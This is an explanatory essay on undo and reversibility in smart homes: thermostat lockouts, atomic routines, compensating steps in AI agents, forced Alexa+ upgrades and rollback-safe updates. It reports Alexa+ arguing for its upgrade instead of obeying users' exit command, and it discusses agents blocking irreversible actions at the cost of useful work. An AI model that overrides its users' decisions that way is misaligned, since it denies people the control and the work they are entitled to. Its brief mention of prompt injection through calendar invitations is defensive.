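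Undoing a command is also different from undoing its effect. Take a house at 72°F (22°C) on an afternoon when it is 95°F (35°C) outside. A demand response programme raises the target to 78°F, so the air conditioning stops. The house then warms at a rate that depends on its *time constant* τ, the time it takes for the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Assume that τ is 12 hours. After *t* hours without cooling, the indoor temperature is

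95 − 23 × e^(−*t*/τ)

The house reaches 78°F when the gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures has shrunk from 23 degrees to 17, which takes τ × ln(23/17), or about 3.6 hours. Someone who then comes home can set the thermostat back to 72°F in a second, but the house needs another three hours to cool to that temperature if the air conditioner can lower it by a net 2°F an hour, also an assumed value. If the event began at 2 p.m., the bedrooms would still be warmer than 72°F at 8:30 p.m.

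| Someone restores the setting after | Indoor temperature by then | Time to cool back to 72°F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73.8°F | 55 minutes |
| 2 hours | 75.5°F | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| 3.6 hours | 78°F | 3 hours |

Real houses are less predictable because sunlight and cooking add heat, and a draughty house with a time constant of six hours would reach 78°F in half the time. But the delay is familiar to anyone who has come home to a hot flat. *Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, tested remote thermostat control in 63 California homes and found that people who opted out tended to set the temperature about a degree beyond where it had been before the event. The delay may explain this, since someone who is still hot after turning the dial may well turn it further.

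### The Colorado lockout

On August 30, 2022, with temperatures in the 90s, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada, near Denver. The thermostat displayed a message saying that the temperature was locked because of an "energy emergency". He had always been able to override similar messages before, but this time he could not, and the thermostat stayed at 78 or 79.

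The utility Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for several hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. All of them had signed up for its AC Rewards programme. Dozens complained on social media, and some reported 88 degrees indoors. Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told the station that this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers couldn't override an event. He blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioners.

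A lock of this kind takes little engineering. Bourg and colleagues list "block override" among the controls that one thermostat brand offers to companies running such programmes. They left it switched off in their own tests. (They don't name the brand, and nothing connects it to Colorado.)

Talarico said he'd had no idea that Xcel could lock him out, and little in the programme's history would have warned him. In the summer of 2020, Xcel called 15 events of four or six hours each, and customers could leave any of them by adjusting the thermostat. In its evaluation of that summer, included in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), the consultancy Guidehouse found that people hesitated to enrol because they didn't want to give up control. It suggested that Xcel promote "customer control of devices" in its marketing. In April 2022, less than five months before the lockout, Xcel announced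 that it would improve its communication about enrolment and events.

Romine defended the programme as voluntary. Customers get $100 for joining and $25 a year, and in return they agree to give up some control. He said the events are "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but help everybody. He could have made a stronger argument from the risk of blackouts. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, and if operators can't cover a shortage, they have to cut off whole neighbourhoods in turn. People who never joined the programme then lose power for air conditioning, fans and medical equipment. On such a day a utility needs a reduction in demand it can count on, and the reduction is less dependable if customers can cancel it as soon as they feel warm.

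### How many people override

The strength of this argument depends on how many customers would have overridden the event. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of "up to 30%" of households, citing the consultancy Navigant's 2017 evaluation of a pilot by the utility National Grid in Massachusetts. A maximum from one pilot is a poor estimate of what usually happens.

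National Grid (2017) emphasised that few customers opted out and that 98% were still in the pilot after two years. Opting out here meant leaving the pilot's electricity rates altogether, so a customer could override the thermostat on every hot day and still count as a participant.

Other sources give lower figures. Bourg and colleagues cite an opt-out rate of 14.8% for California in the 2019 season, which reduced the programmes' total effect by the same percentage. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), from the association of US rural electric cooperatives (NRECA), reports 13% for summer events and 6% for winter ones.

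| Programme | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| National Grid pilot, Massachusetts | Up to 30% | Households that overrode the thermostat during events |
| California, 2019 | 14.8% | Opt-outs over the season |
| NRECA pilot | 13% in summer, 6% in winter | Opt-outs from events |
| Xcel, Colorado, 2020 | 20% | Survey respondents who said they had opted out |

The Colorado figure is the most relevant to the lockout, since it comes from the same programme, but it needs some unpacking. Guidehouse surveyed 220 people after events, and only 97 of them (44%) knew that there had been one. Of those, 44% said they had opted out. Guidehouse assumed that nobody else had, which gives about 20% overall. The great majority of those who opted out had noticed the heat rather than a notification. A low override rate can therefore mean that people were comfortable, or that they didn't know there was anything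 to override. (Memory isn't very reliable here either. When Guidehouse surveyed 83 people after a day without an event, 13 said there had been one.)

The lock may have added roughly 4 megawatts to the programme's demand reduction. If each of 22,000 homes reduces its demand by 0.9 kilowatts, close to the summer average in NRECA's pilot, the total is about 20 megawatts with everyone locked in and about 16 if a fifth override. The extra 4 megawatts could matter in an emergency, but they are a fifth of what the programme delivers. Bourg and colleagues found in a small sample that opt-out rates stayed steady as the temperature rose, so overrides may not increase on the hottest days, when the grid most needs the reduction.

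### The case for an exception

The same arithmetic suggests that Xcel could have allowed exceptions. If 5% of the homes had been able to leave, the programme would have lost about 1 megawatt and kept most of the extra demand reduction from the lock.

Denver7 mentions no exceptions. A medical exception would let people keep control of their thermostats if heat is dangerous for them. Advance registration would cover people with a long-standing illness but miss a visitor, a newborn, or someone who came down with a fever that morning, so people also need to be able to claim the exception at the thermostat. Some would claim it just because they were hot, but a utility could tolerate quite a few such claims at about a kilowatt each.

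A heat exception would end the lock automatically when the thermostat measures a certain indoor temperature, say 82°F. Nobody would have to disclose an illness or even be awake, so it would also work for a sleeping baby. It would probably have unlocked the thermostats in the homes that reached 88°F. Guidehouse had suggested a year earlier that Xcel consider a temperature threshold, if the programme didn't already have one. But an upstairs bedroom can be much hotter than the hall where the thermostat is, so a utility would do best to offer both exceptions.

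With both in place and a plain warning at enrolment, a rare lock to prevent a blackout seems defensible. Without them, people who can't safely wait out the event lose the one protection that earlier customers had. Talarico told Denver7 that he considers an emergency to be danger to "life, limb". That is a reasonable test both for imposing a lock and for granting an exception to it.

### Routines that stop halfway

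Reversing a thermostat change means restoring one setting, but many household actions come in groups. Suppose Maria has a routine for leaving home that lowers the heating, locks the door, closes the skylight and arms the alarm, and the skylight jams. If the system carries on, it arms the alarm with the skylight open. If it stops, the heating is down and the door is locked, but the alarm is off. Either way, the house is left in a mixed state Maria never asked for while she is on her way to work. A lost network message can be worse, because the software may be unable to determine whether the skylight received the command.

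Two routines that run at the same time can also leave devices in a mixed state. If one turns all the lights off while another turns them all on, some may end up on and others off, depending on which command reached each light last.

Databases have faced the problem of half-finished actions for decades. A bank transfer that stops halfway, for example, can take money from one account without adding it to the other. *Home, SafeHome, and Smart Reliability with Visibility and Atomicity* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies the databases' solution to homes. Its system, SafeHome, provides *atomicity*, meaning that either all of a routine's required commands take effect or none do. If a required command fails, SafeHome abandons the routine and puts any devices it has already changed back in their earlier states. Users can mark a command as optional, so that a broken porch light doesn't stop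 the doors from locking.

SafeHome also manages routines that overlap. Its strictest mode runs one routine at a time, which guarantees order but could keep someone waiting for the lights until another routine has finished with the dishwasher. Its loosest mode lets routines overlap as long as they end in a state they could have reached by running one after another. In experiments with household workloads, this mode was at most 23% slower than running the routines with no coordination, a difference nobody would notice for most routines.

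Atomicity restores only the state of the devices. If SafeHome rolls back a routine that ran the sprinkler, the sprinkler turns off but the lawn stays wet. All-or-nothing execution suits a routine for leaving for work, but sometimes a household wouldn't want the rollback. If a fire routine unlocks the front door and then fails to sound the siren, the door should stay unlocked, because people in a fire want whatever part of the routine works.

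### Compensating steps in agents

An agent that deals with people outside the home can't simply restore their earlier state, so it needs compensating steps. The usual model is the *saga*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

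Suppose the agent arranges the oven repair by booking a repairer for Thursday at ten, moving Maria's meeting and messaging Ruth to ask her to let him in. The repairer then cancels. The agent messages Ruth that nobody is coming, moves the meeting back if Maria's colleagues are still free, and looks for another repairer. These steps compensate for the original actions but fall far short of undoing them, because Ruth has read two messages and Maria's colleagues have changed their calendars twice.

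An agent may need to undo its actions in reverse order. If it disarmed the alarm and then opened a window, it has to close the window before it arms the alarm again.

According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the system SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it draws up the plan. Another system, STRATUS, lists everything it has done, and a separate undo agent works back through the list.

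Zhai and colleagues' Revision Absorber handles cases where users change their minds while the agent is working. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it as far as possible, and then replans the rest. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as arranging a trip, the method did about as well as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

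In a household the method would sometimes undo too much. Suppose the agent books a restaurant, orders a taxi for half past six and tells Ruth that her dinner is in the fridge, and Maria then asks for the restaurant next door. The Absorber would also cancel the taxi and send Ruth a correction, although the taxi and the original message still fit the plan. Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule picks the best point to go back to, but the proof doesn't cover changing one booking and leaving the rest alone. Their published procedure also works forward from the conflict, so it would arm the alarm while the window was open.

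POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues, checks whether an agent's actions can be reversed before the agent takes them. It looks up how to reverse each proposed action in a hand-written catalogue, scores the whole sequence by its least reversible step, and blocks the sequence if the score is below 0.8. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It improved the average result in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but the stronger models often did worse, and one model's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so POLAR may have stopped some damage that they don't reflect. But people often want things done that can't be reversed, and an assistant that refused to send any message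 because it couldn't unsend it would be of little use.

Asking the user before acting is less restrictive than refusing to act, but it can mean frequent interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under a rule that requires asking the user about compensable, hard-to-recover and irreversible actions, and about some attempts to send data out. Users would have faced at least one question in 651 of the 770 harmless tasks that the agent had completed successfully.

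Another approach is to show the classes to the user. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, which marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible and lets the user list facts that must not change. Someone postponing a meeting could protect their flight booking, for instance. A separate program then checks the screen to see whether the agent has complied. In a 37-person study, participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed the same outcomes, so the study can't show that TaskVM helped people recover from more mistakes.

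These systems are exceptions. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that, like household assistants, keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 27 offer any form of rollback. The 27 cover three kinds: correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last the most important and the rarest. Their count covers research papers, not product features such as a shop's cancel button. But if an assistant finds out in March that it misunderstood an instruction in January, there is little research on how it could trace and repair what it has done since.

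### Conditions of a usable undo

Waghmare and Sufi warn that "there is an undo command" is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone, although a working undo does make acting alone easier to justify, as the threshold arithmetic showed. Their experiments used files, databases and web browsers, but undo can fail in much the same ways at home. For a household, a usable undo has to meet five conditions.

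First, somebody has to notice in time. In the warm house, the same command took 55 minutes to work when it was given after one hour, and three hours when it was given after 3.6 hours.

The system also needs a complete record of the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain box, Safari did not, and all three lost text in a richer editor. The earlier state of Maria's heating also included a schedule, which would have lowered the temperature from 20 to 16 at eleven. If "undo" sets a fixed target of 20, the boiler maintains that temperature all night. Software should therefore save both the temperature and the schedule before it changes anything. Waghmare and Sufi sensibly add that if saving the earlier state fails, the software should stop treating the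 action as restorable.

A person who wants to undo an action needs the authority to do so. If the undo button is in Maria's app, Ruth can't undo the action herself, and in Colorado, nobody in the house could for a few hours. The household can't restore the old dental appointment either, since only the dentist's office can give back the slot. For heating, lights and blinds, a wall control is enough as long as nobody has locked it.

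Undoing an agent's action has to preserve changes made after it. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, another edit followed, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's work. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later edit every time. A method that compares versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits were on the same line. When a colleague had saved new work after the agent in Git, a system programmers use to track versions, the command to step back by one version removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place.

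In Maria's house, for example, the software might start an evening scene at seven that dims the lamps, lowers the blinds and turns the heating down from 20 to 17 degrees. At half past seven, Ruth turns the heating up to 21. At eight, Tom says "undo that". If the system restores everything to how it was before the scene, it turns Ruth's 21 down to 20. If it reverses only the most recent change, it cancels Ruth's change and leaves the lamps dim. It should brighten the lamps, raise the blinds, leave the heating at 21 and tell Tom why it didn't change the heating.

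Finally, whoever makes a reversal necessary should pay for it. If Maria changes her mind about a restaurant, it is fair for her to pay the cancellation fee. If the software misread her calendar, the company that supplies it should pay. Fair compensation is harder to settle when the harm is discomfort. Xcel's $25 a year, spread over 15 events like those of 2020, comes to about $1.67 per event, or 28 to 42 cents for each hour in a warmer house. That may be fair to someone who chose to take part, but the credit appears on the account holder's bill even if someone else was in the hot bedroom.

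## Software updates that change the assistant itself

The kitchen speaker's midnight update was the only event of Maria's evening that bothered nobody at the time. It could still matter more than the cold bedroom, because an update changes how a device behaves from then on.

People grant a standing permission based on what the device can do at the time. Suppose Maria allowed voice purchases in 2022, when Alexa could do little more than reorder an item she named. If Amazon then replaces Alexa with an assistant that suggests products and looks for deals, her setting stays on but covers much more. About a month after the US launch of Alexa+, Modern Retail reported Amazon's claim that customers complete three times as many purchases through it as through the old version. Many of those customers had asked for early access, so they may be keener shoppers than average. But a household that was comfortable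 with voice purchases when it rarely made any through the old assistant would have good reason to review its settings.

An update can also change the log, the override and the undo command. For example, a redesign that hides the button for holding a temperature gives people less control over every later heating change.

### Fixes, features, replacements and withdrawals

Updates differ in how much they affect earlier permissions.

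| Kind of update | Example | Effect on earlier permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix | DJI closes a hole that exposed its robot vacuums | Usually none, because the device does the same things as before |
| Feature change | Sonos redesigns the app for its speakers | Some cover more than before, or less |
| Replacement of the assistant | Amazon switches customers from Alexa to Alexa+ | All of them now apply to software that interprets requests differently |
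| Withdrawal of a function | Google ends app control of early Nest thermostats | Some no longer have any effect |

Google's withdrawal took effect in October 2025 for the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat. The dial on the wall still worked, so someone like Ruth would hardly have noticed, but owners could no longer check or change the temperature from work. A withdrawal can also remove a protection, as when Amazon ended on-device voice processing.

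Permission given at setup can easily cover security fixes, because they repair a defect and leave the owner with the product she chose. The claim that it also covers a different assistant several years later is much harder to defend. One download often combines several kinds of update, so the owner can't accept the security fix and refuse the rest.

### The switch to Alexa+

In January 2026, Amazon began moving Prime members in the United States from the original Alexa to Alexa+ without asking them. Android Authority reported that members received a message announcing the upgrade as a free perk, with a confirmation email to follow. The message said they could go back afterwards by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+", but gave them no way to decline beforehand. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* quotes Amazon as writing that the upgrade "won't require any action from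 you". Amazon confirmed to The Verge that it switches eligible Echo devices by default, according to Storyboard18.

Some users evidently didn't get the message in time. *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026) describes many Reddit users who noticed the upgrade only when Alexa began to sound or behave differently. One user had repeatedly told Alexa not to enable the upgrade, then woke up to a new voice. "It's quite unnerving that it did so without my permission", the user wrote (quoted in Thubron, *Amazon Prime members are being auto-upgraded to Alexa+ whether they want it*).

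The new voice was the only sign of the update for other occupants. It made the update easier to notice than most, but a child who heard it couldn't have known whether the speaker was broken, a parent had picked another voice, or Amazon had replaced the software.

Amazon changed the assistant on its own, although the switch was not urgent and the company could email every affected customer. Including a link to decline in the message would have created an objection model, in which the switch goes ahead unless the customer objects. Even that would not have been enough for the customer who had already refused, because her refusals were much better evidence of what she wanted than silence would have been.

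In Amazon's defence, Alexa+ costs Prime members nothing extra, and users are supposed to be able to switch back by saying one sentence. Many people prefer it. A reviewer for Consumer Reports called it a big step forward, especially for controlling a smart home, despite occasional glitches. The complaints come mostly from Reddit, and the news reports don't include figures for how many people switched back. But Amazon had its own reasons for a fast rollout. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* describes Alexa+ as the company's hub for advertising on connected devices and predicts that the upgrade will reach most of the 22.7% of Americans who use Alexa.

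Amazon's own account leaves out the automatic switch. Its announcement that Alexa+ was available throughout the United States, last updated on September 1, tells Prime members they can start by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+" (Amazon, 2026). An Amazon help page for families recommends that all adult members "accept the upgrade invitation". A customer who read only these pages would conclude that Alexa+ comes to people who ask for it. Amazon was more open about its televisions. WOWO's *Your Fire TV May Have a New AI Assistant* reports that Amazon is rolling out Alexa+ to supported Fire TV devices automatically, without requiring a Prime membership or any activation.

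Customers can return to the old assistant, though not exactly as it was. According to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, people can say "End Alexa+", and household members can do this without affecting the account holder's subscription. That is an advantage over an undo button in Maria's app. After the command, the device returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode turned on, which keeps the speaker listening briefly after each answer so that people needn't repeat the wake word. If someone previously had the mode off, their speaker will listen for longer than it used to until they turn the mode off again.

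Ticong reports that the exit command failed for some users even after several attempts, and that a handful heard Alexa+ defend the upgrade instead of carrying out the command. According to Storyboard18, others said they received repeated prompts to upgrade again after switching back.

At least in Germany, users could still switch from Alexa+ back to the original Alexa in November 2026. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), Martin Thalberg describes trying Alexa+ after buying a new device and switching back after a week. He writes that when he named a lamp and a brightness, Alexa+ would try to turn up the heating. BGR's *Every Amazon Echo Speaker Compatible With Alexa+* lists devices that can't run the new assistant, such as the first Echo and Echo Dot. Amazon needs the original Alexa for these devices, which gives it a practical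 reason to keep the old assistant running but doesn't oblige it to do so.

### The case for installing without asking

The best argument for automatic updates is security. Most people are slow to install fixes, and an insecure device can harm people outside the household. This argument has little to do with updates that give the assistant a new voice.

In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015) used five years of data from 8.4 million computers to measure how quickly the computers received fixes for 1,593 security holes in ten common programs. By the time attackers had a working way to exploit a hole, a median of at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the fix. Programs that updated automatically received fixes significantly faster.

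In *Why Silent Updates Boost Web Browser Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) used Google's server logs to compare how quickly users of four browsers updated. Three weeks after a new release, 97% of users had it on Chrome, which installed updates without asking. The figure was 85% for Firefox, which checked for updates itself but involved the user in installing them. It was 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera, whose users had to reinstall the whole program. One of the two researchers worked for Google, which makes Chrome. People who choose different browsers may also differ in how careful they are, but the gap between 97% and 24% is too large for that alone to explain.

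Both studies are old and concern computers. Without automatic updates, home devices would probably do worse than computers, because few people check whether their thermostat or vacuum cleaner needs an update.

The Mirai attacks of 2016 are the standard example of harm to outsiders. Mirai was a program that took over cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a list of factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that it controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. In October 2016, attackers used such devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people in the United States couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix. The cameras' owners had little reason to notice. Because an insecure device can harm people outside the household, the household's consent can't settle whether it should remain insecure.

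Tech Times' *Programmer Accidentally Hacks 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums Using a PlayStation Controller* describes a more recent case. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese company DJI, with a games controller. He used the coding assistant Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicates with DJI's servers. The servers then treated him as an authorised user of about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could get their cleaning maps and battery levels and, in some cases, live pictures and sound from inside people's homes.

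DJI first issued partial fixes and closed the hole completely only after journalists showed that access was still possible. It then rolled out automatic updates in early 2026. An owner who had to approve the fix would have gained nothing by waiting, and her camera would have stayed open. But DJI attributed the flaw to permissions on its own servers, where owners couldn't have repaired it. The case supports letting a company close its own security holes at once, but it is little help in deciding whether a company may change how somebody's vacuum cleaner behaves.

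### When the update causes the failure

The person in the home can't prepare for an update she doesn't know about, so when one goes wrong, she first has to find out what happened.

In January 2016, Nick Bilton and his wife woke at four in the morning because their baby was crying. They had set their Nest thermostat to 70°F, but it was off and the baby's room was 64°F. Bilton described the incident in *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, in The New York Times. Matt Rogers, one of Nest's founders, told him that a December update had introduced a bug that appeared after about two weeks and drained the battery. To restart the thermostat, owners had to take it off the wall, charge it with a USB cable and follow several more steps. Nest said it had solved the problem for 99.5% of its customers, but the fix couldn't help anyone whose pipes had already frozen while they were away.

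In August 2017, the lock maker LockState sent one model of its connected locks an update meant for another. About 500 locks lost their connection to the company's servers, so it couldn't repair them remotely, as Ars Technica reported in *Update gone wrong leaves 500 smart locks inoperable*. Some were on homes that people rented out through Airbnb. Owners could send in part of the lock and wait about a week, or wait two weeks or more for a replacement. The physical key still worked, but a guest who had been given only a code would have been locked out.

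In May 2024, Sonos deliberately replaced the app for its speakers with a redesigned one that lacked familiar functions, including sleep timers and editing the song queue. Many customers also found it slow or unreliable. Patrick Spence, then chief executive, apologised in July. Sonos considered bringing back the old app but concluded that this would make matters worse, because since May it had also changed the speaker and server software that the old app relied on. It expected fixing the problems to cost $20 million to $30 million in the short term.

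These cases show that installing every update at once, for everyone, has its own risks, though they can't show how often updates fail. Engineers have good methods for reducing those risks.

### Two copies and a way back

A *rollback* returns software or a device to an earlier recorded state. The most reliable method is to give the device room for two complete copies of its system software, as many Android phones have.

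1. The thermostat runs from copy A and keeps heating the house while it writes the new version over copy B.
2. It checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the new version and confirms that the version is for this model.
3. It restarts from copy B on a trial basis.
4. It runs a *health check*, for example whether the temperature reading is plausible, the boiler responds and the server is within reach.
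5. If the check succeeds, it marks copy B as good. If it fails, or if copy B won't start after a few attempts, the thermostat restarts from copy A.

Step 2 would have stopped the LockState update, and if it hadn't, step 5 could have restored the locks. The method needs extra storage, which adds to the cost of a cheap device. It can also fail if the new version converts the heating schedule into a format that the old one can't read, so the device has to save a copy of its old settings too.

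A health check that takes ten minutes can't catch a bug that takes two weeks to appear. For this, manufacturers use a *staged release*, in which they send the update to a small share of devices first. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of devices, the chance that it appears at least once among the first *n* is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a fault affects one thermostat in a thousand, the chance that at least one updated device has it is about 9.5% with 100 devices and 99.3% with 5,000. A company with 500,000 thermostats would therefore almost certainly see the fault after updating 1% of them, as long as it waits long enough for the fault to appear and the affected devices can still report it. Nest would have had to wait more than two weeks at the first stage alone. Waiting that long is sensible for a new menu but dangerous when the update fixes a security hole that burglars already know about. The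 households in the first 1% ought to be volunteers, preferably ones without a newborn if the update goes out in winter.

### Why some devices refuse to go back

Suppose version 1.0 of a camera's software has a flaw that lets strangers watch, and a later version fixes it. An attacker can't install his own software because it lacks the manufacturer's signature. But version 1.0 is signed, so if the camera still accepts it, he can reinstall it and exploit the flaw.

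Manufacturers use an *anti-rollback counter* to stop devices from installing older versions with known security holes. Each version carries a security number, which the maker raises when it fixes a serious hole. The device stores the highest number it has accepted in protected memory, where the number can only go up, and refuses any version with a lower one. In a careful design, the device raises the stored number only after the new version passes its health check, so it can still return to the previous version if the update fails immediately. After that, it can't return to any version with a lower number.

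Security conflicts with reversibility here. If the camera lets its owner reinstall an older version to get the old menus back, an attacker can reinstall that version to exploit a vulnerability the update fixed. The camera can't tell the two apart, since both offer it software with a valid signature. Requiring someone to press a button on the device would keep out attackers on the internet, but not an abusive partner who lives in the house.

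How much the owner loses depends on what the maker put in the update. For example, a single update might fix a security hole and also introduce a new assistant.

| Version | Contents | Security number | Can a device on version 2.0 return to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Old assistant, hole open | 1 | No |
| 1.1 | Old assistant, hole closed | 2 | Yes |
| 2.0 | New assistant, hole closed | 2 | Already there |

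If the maker releases version 1.1 before 2.0, a customer who dislikes the new assistant can go back to the old one without reopening the security hole. If the maker goes straight from 1.0 to 2.0, she has to choose between keeping the old assistant and fixing the hole before she updates, and she cannot go back afterwards. The counter works the same way in both cases.

Alexa+ avoids this conflict because Amazon runs the assistant mostly on its own servers and can choose which version responds. A customer's ability to return to the old version therefore depends entirely on Amazon keeping it running and secure.

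### Shipping fixes without the features

Separating fixes from features also makes people more willing to accept the fixes. Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014), in *Betrayed by Updates*, interviewed 37 Windows users and found that people who had bad experiences with updates, even just an unwelcome change to the menus, often avoided later ones, including those that mattered for security. The study is too small to show how common this reaction is, but it suggests that the Alexa+ switch could lead customers to distrust anything that installs itself, an effect that Amazon's sales figures don't measure.

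Manufacturers object to the expense of letting customers refuse updates. As long as customers can stay on version 1.1, the manufacturer has to fix and test the next security hole in two versions. If customers could refuse each new feature individually, ten features would give 1,024 possible combinations (2 to the tenth power), which no company could test. More realistically, manufacturers could keep the last version before a major change secure for a fixed period, such as two years, and tell customers the end date in advance.

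Sometimes a security fix can't be separated from a change in what the assistant does. If the security flaw is in remote access itself, fixing it may mean removing the feature. Language models make this problem more common. A company that retrains its assistant to resist instructions planted in calendar invitations may also change how it interprets "make it cosy in here". The company can at least describe both effects and test old household commands on the new model before it replaces the old one.

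### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) puts much of this into law for connected products sold in the EU. Products must be able to receive security updates. Where applicable, these must install automatically by default within an appropriate time, with a clear and easy way to opt out. Users must be told about available updates and be able to postpone them. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from updates that change functions.

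Manufacturers must normally handle security holes for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. The Act also covers a manufacturer's remote data processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act could therefore cover a flaw like DJI's, in the servers behind a vacuum cleaner, even if the vacuum itself had no flaw.

Opting out of updates may leave a camera open to malware like Mirai, but without that option, a household would have no defence against a maker whose updates keep breaking its locks. Postponing an update is better for most people, since they can avoid installing it on a freezing night and still get the fix.

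The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, including for products already on the market. The rules on updates apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act wouldn't prohibit another switch like the one to Alexa+, because it doesn't require consent to new functions. The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 comes closer by letting consumers end a contract free of charge within 30 days if a trader changes a digital service in a way that harms their use of it more than slightly. They don't have this right if the trader lets them keep the service unchanged. It's unclear whether the right covers the assistant in a speaker, since software sold as part of a product falls under a separate directive that has no such rule.

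Most of the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to devices sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. A security fix that doesn't change the device's purpose generally isn't a substantial modification, but a new assistant could be one if it changes the purpose the maker originally assessed. A company that replaces the software in Maria's old speaker in 2028 may therefore have to make the whole device comply with the Act.
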